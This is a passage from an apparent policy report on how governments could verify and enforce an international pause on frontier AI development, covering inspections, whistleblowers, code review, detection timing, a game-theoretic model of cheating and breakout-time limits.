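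People are easier to find, because perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, as they can interview chemical plant staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families. Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programs quickly, and he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects.

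Automation would weaken monitoring that relies on whistleblowers, interviews and defectors. Suppose each person on a secret project independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report in a year is about 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and the project needs only ten people, the chance falls below 10%. The AI systems that replace staff can't be usefully interviewed, and they don't defect.

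AI systems leave records if they run on chips that inspectors can monitor. A program could read people's instructions to models and the models' responses, and flag forbidden research. Another could review a company's code and experiment logs. Scher thinks such automated methods are the best way to monitor companies that have declared themselves to inspectors. AI companies already scan the use of their models for other kinds of abuse, so scanning for AI research would be a small addition, but proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covers everything would be much harder.

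Companies could also register research plans in advance. Registration wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat, but the company could no longer claim that nobody knew the work was forbidden. Full-time inspectors inside the companies could then compare the plans with what staff were doing. These inspectors would resemble embedded evaluators, except that their main task would be to look for breaches. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978.

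Scher's most promising idea for declared data centres is to review the code of training runs for methods that nobody has published or declared. A secret group may be able to invent a method with eight chips, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a frontier model needs far more chips. If the group tried to use a large monitored data centre, reviewers could notice the unfamiliar method. Code review doesn't help if the group has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

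### Safety research during a waiting period

Amodei's proposed waiting period would probably exempt some safety research, so somebody would have to distinguish it from capabilities research. That is hard because some research advances both. For example, training a model to remember its instructions can make it better behaved and more useful.

Inspectors can easily look at a sample of projects. Suppose a company labels 300 projects as safety research during the slowdown, but 15 of them are really meant to improve its next model. An auditor who examines 30 at random has about an 80% chance of picking at least one of those 15. If the auditor recognises such a project only half the time, the chance of catching the company falls to just over half. A clear rule about what counts as safety research therefore helps more than extra inspectors.

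Lifland and colleagues would prefer exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. For compute shares, their alternative is to publish the results of safety work. This is poorly suited to a waiting period, because experiments on the newest model may reveal how the company built it, and experiments on anything else would be less relevant. They also suggest that auditors could estimate how much a company would gain from any capability insights its safety research produced.

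Inspectors could avoid some of these arguments by checking where the results are used. A company could use the new model for declared safety work during the wait, but could not put the resulting code, data or methods into its successor until the wait was over. The review of training code that Scher proposes could check this. A useful safety method might then reach the next model up to 90 days late, but that delay seems acceptable for a rule that doesn't depend on the researchers' intentions. The rule would not stop researchers from remembering what they had learned.

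### Detecting a breach in time

Monitoring can enforce a limit only if others find a breach and respond before the violator gains a dangerous lead:

time to detect + time to respond < time to a dangerous lead

Suppose a secret project needs ten months to gain such a lead. Inspectors visit every six months and take a month to confirm what they have found, and governments need another two months to respond. In the worst case, the project starts just after a visit and the response comes nine months later, one month before the project would gain its lead.

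If better AI systems let the project reach its goal in five months, a worst case of nine months is far too slow, but monthly visits would reduce it to four. If the project needs only two and a half months, no schedule of visits is fast enough, because confirming the breach and responding take three months. The governments would then have to agree on a response in advance, or keep AI development further from the danger.

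A judge's speed also matters. A panel that spends four months hearing both sides may reach a better finding about a breach, but in most of these examples the violator would already have won by then.

### Why an agreement may have a time limit

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how this race changes during a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower both stop improving their AI. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed. It needs longer than six months because 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

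Both countries double their compute every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can close the same gap faster. The follower needs only 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. An alarm ten months into the project would come early enough if the project began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

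Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In his main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both countries keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. When one country catches the other in time, it resumes development and both get 1. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2

which equals 2.5 when *q* is about 32%. Monitoring that catches one cheat in three is therefore enough to make cheating unattractive. The shorter the time available, the higher the monthly chance of detection has to be. It must be at least about 0.383/*w*, where *w* is the number of months the follower needs to catch up.

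Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. In the example, the most they will pay for is about a 5.6% chance of detection each month.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monthly chance of detection needed | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | Yes |
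| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though the follower is still as far behind as on the first day. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last 31.8 months of the planned 36-month pause. If it costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If two months pass between detecting a breach and resuming development, cooperation can last only 10.9 months. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months.

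Rivals of similar strength have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the standard monitoring cost, the two would not agree even at the start. This matters for Plan A, which calls for a five-year pause, although that pause would begin at a higher level of capability than Gan's.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. His model also assumes that every alarm is true. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and either country could then resume development for no good reason. The follower's lead would also be temporary. Even if it cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months before resuming, the leader would still reach the final stage first. The time limit therefore matters only if a country could do something decisive with a short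 lead.

In the example, a country that cheats despite just enough monitoring to deter cheating still has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. The lower level may be enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it offers little protection against a reckless one.

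Still, the general result is plausible, and it implies that inspections have to become faster as the pause goes on unless the countries slow the growth of compute that can train models. The hardwired pause would slow that growth. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows, so it would stay the same if that capacity stayed fixed. Improved methods could still shorten it, which is another reason to monitor research.

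### Setting the limit by breakout time

Governments could also set the limit so that they would have enough time to respond. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, takes this idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. The AI version would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from permitted technology would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous abilities, including fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and help with biological attacks.

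The margin is large because estimates of AI progress are uncertain. If the estimate is three years, the actual time might be one year, which would still give governments some time to act, but if the estimate is one year, the actual time might be four months. Even a harmless model can be too advanced to permit, because it would help a violator finish the remaining work quickly.

Suppose the breakout time is 30 months, and then somebody publishes a training method that doubles the speed of research. The breakout time falls to 15 months. To restore it, the authorities could withdraw the best permitted model or reduce the number of chips that any organisation may hold. If quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, they would have to cut the number of chips to a quarter.

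The post therefore proposes letting the authorities lower the limit and, if necessary, order companies to destroy a model's weights. It already supports destroying the weights of GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's models, since full recursive self-improvement may be only one or two years away. Companies would fight such an order fiercely, and it wouldn't work for models whose weights anyone can download.

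A judge would do better to ask about breakout time than about whether the newest model is dangerous, because breakout time connects the limit to the time governments need to respond. But the answer would be much less certain than it was for Iran, where inspectors could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and physicists could calculate how fast the centrifuges worked. Nobody can calculate how long a team would take to make discoveries that have not been made yet. Experts would have to estimate it, and they would disagree, as they do about other risk estimates.

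Monitoring can't guarantee that countries will stay in an agreement. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits in its nuclear deal, but the United States left the deal in 2018.

### Secrecy, privacy and control of the monitoring system

Inspectors who can see what a chip is computing may also learn how a company builds its models. A list of data centres that is useful to inspectors would also help an enemy choose targets. According to research Gan cites, arms control is rare partly because the openness that proves compliance can make a country less secure. His own model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, so governments may accept less monitoring than he calculates.

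Automated monitoring could protect some secrets, because a program could scan a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contains forbidden research. Both countries would have to trust the program, make sure it is given the right code and keep the company from tricking it. Monitoring AI use raises a wider privacy problem because the records include what ordinary customers ask. Doctors, lawyers and journalists would have good reason to object if their own or a foreign government could read those records.

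Scher warns that governments could use these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes the least intrusive, while employee monitoring and searches need much stronger safeguards. Some opponents of a global pause fear that the institutions needed to enforce it could make a permanent tyranny possible. That danger depends partly on the tool, because an inspector who counts chips gains little power over anybody, while an authority that licenses every AI chip could shut down a company, a hospital system or a country's economy.

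Who holds that power would depend on how many signatures such a licence required. If the United States and China both had to sign before a chip could run, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. If one signature were enough, neither could stop the other from running its chips, so the licence would enforce nothing between them. They could limit the danger of a shutdown by requiring licences only for training and leaving chips free to run approved models. A refusal would then stop new development but not the services people already depend on.

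Whoever operates the monitoring system can influence the judge by choosing which alarms to pass on. So the judge should have direct access to the records, and each side should be able to challenge an alarm it thinks is false or report one the operator ignored. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. Doing so would give the two governments time to settle these rules before either has a breach to hide or allege.
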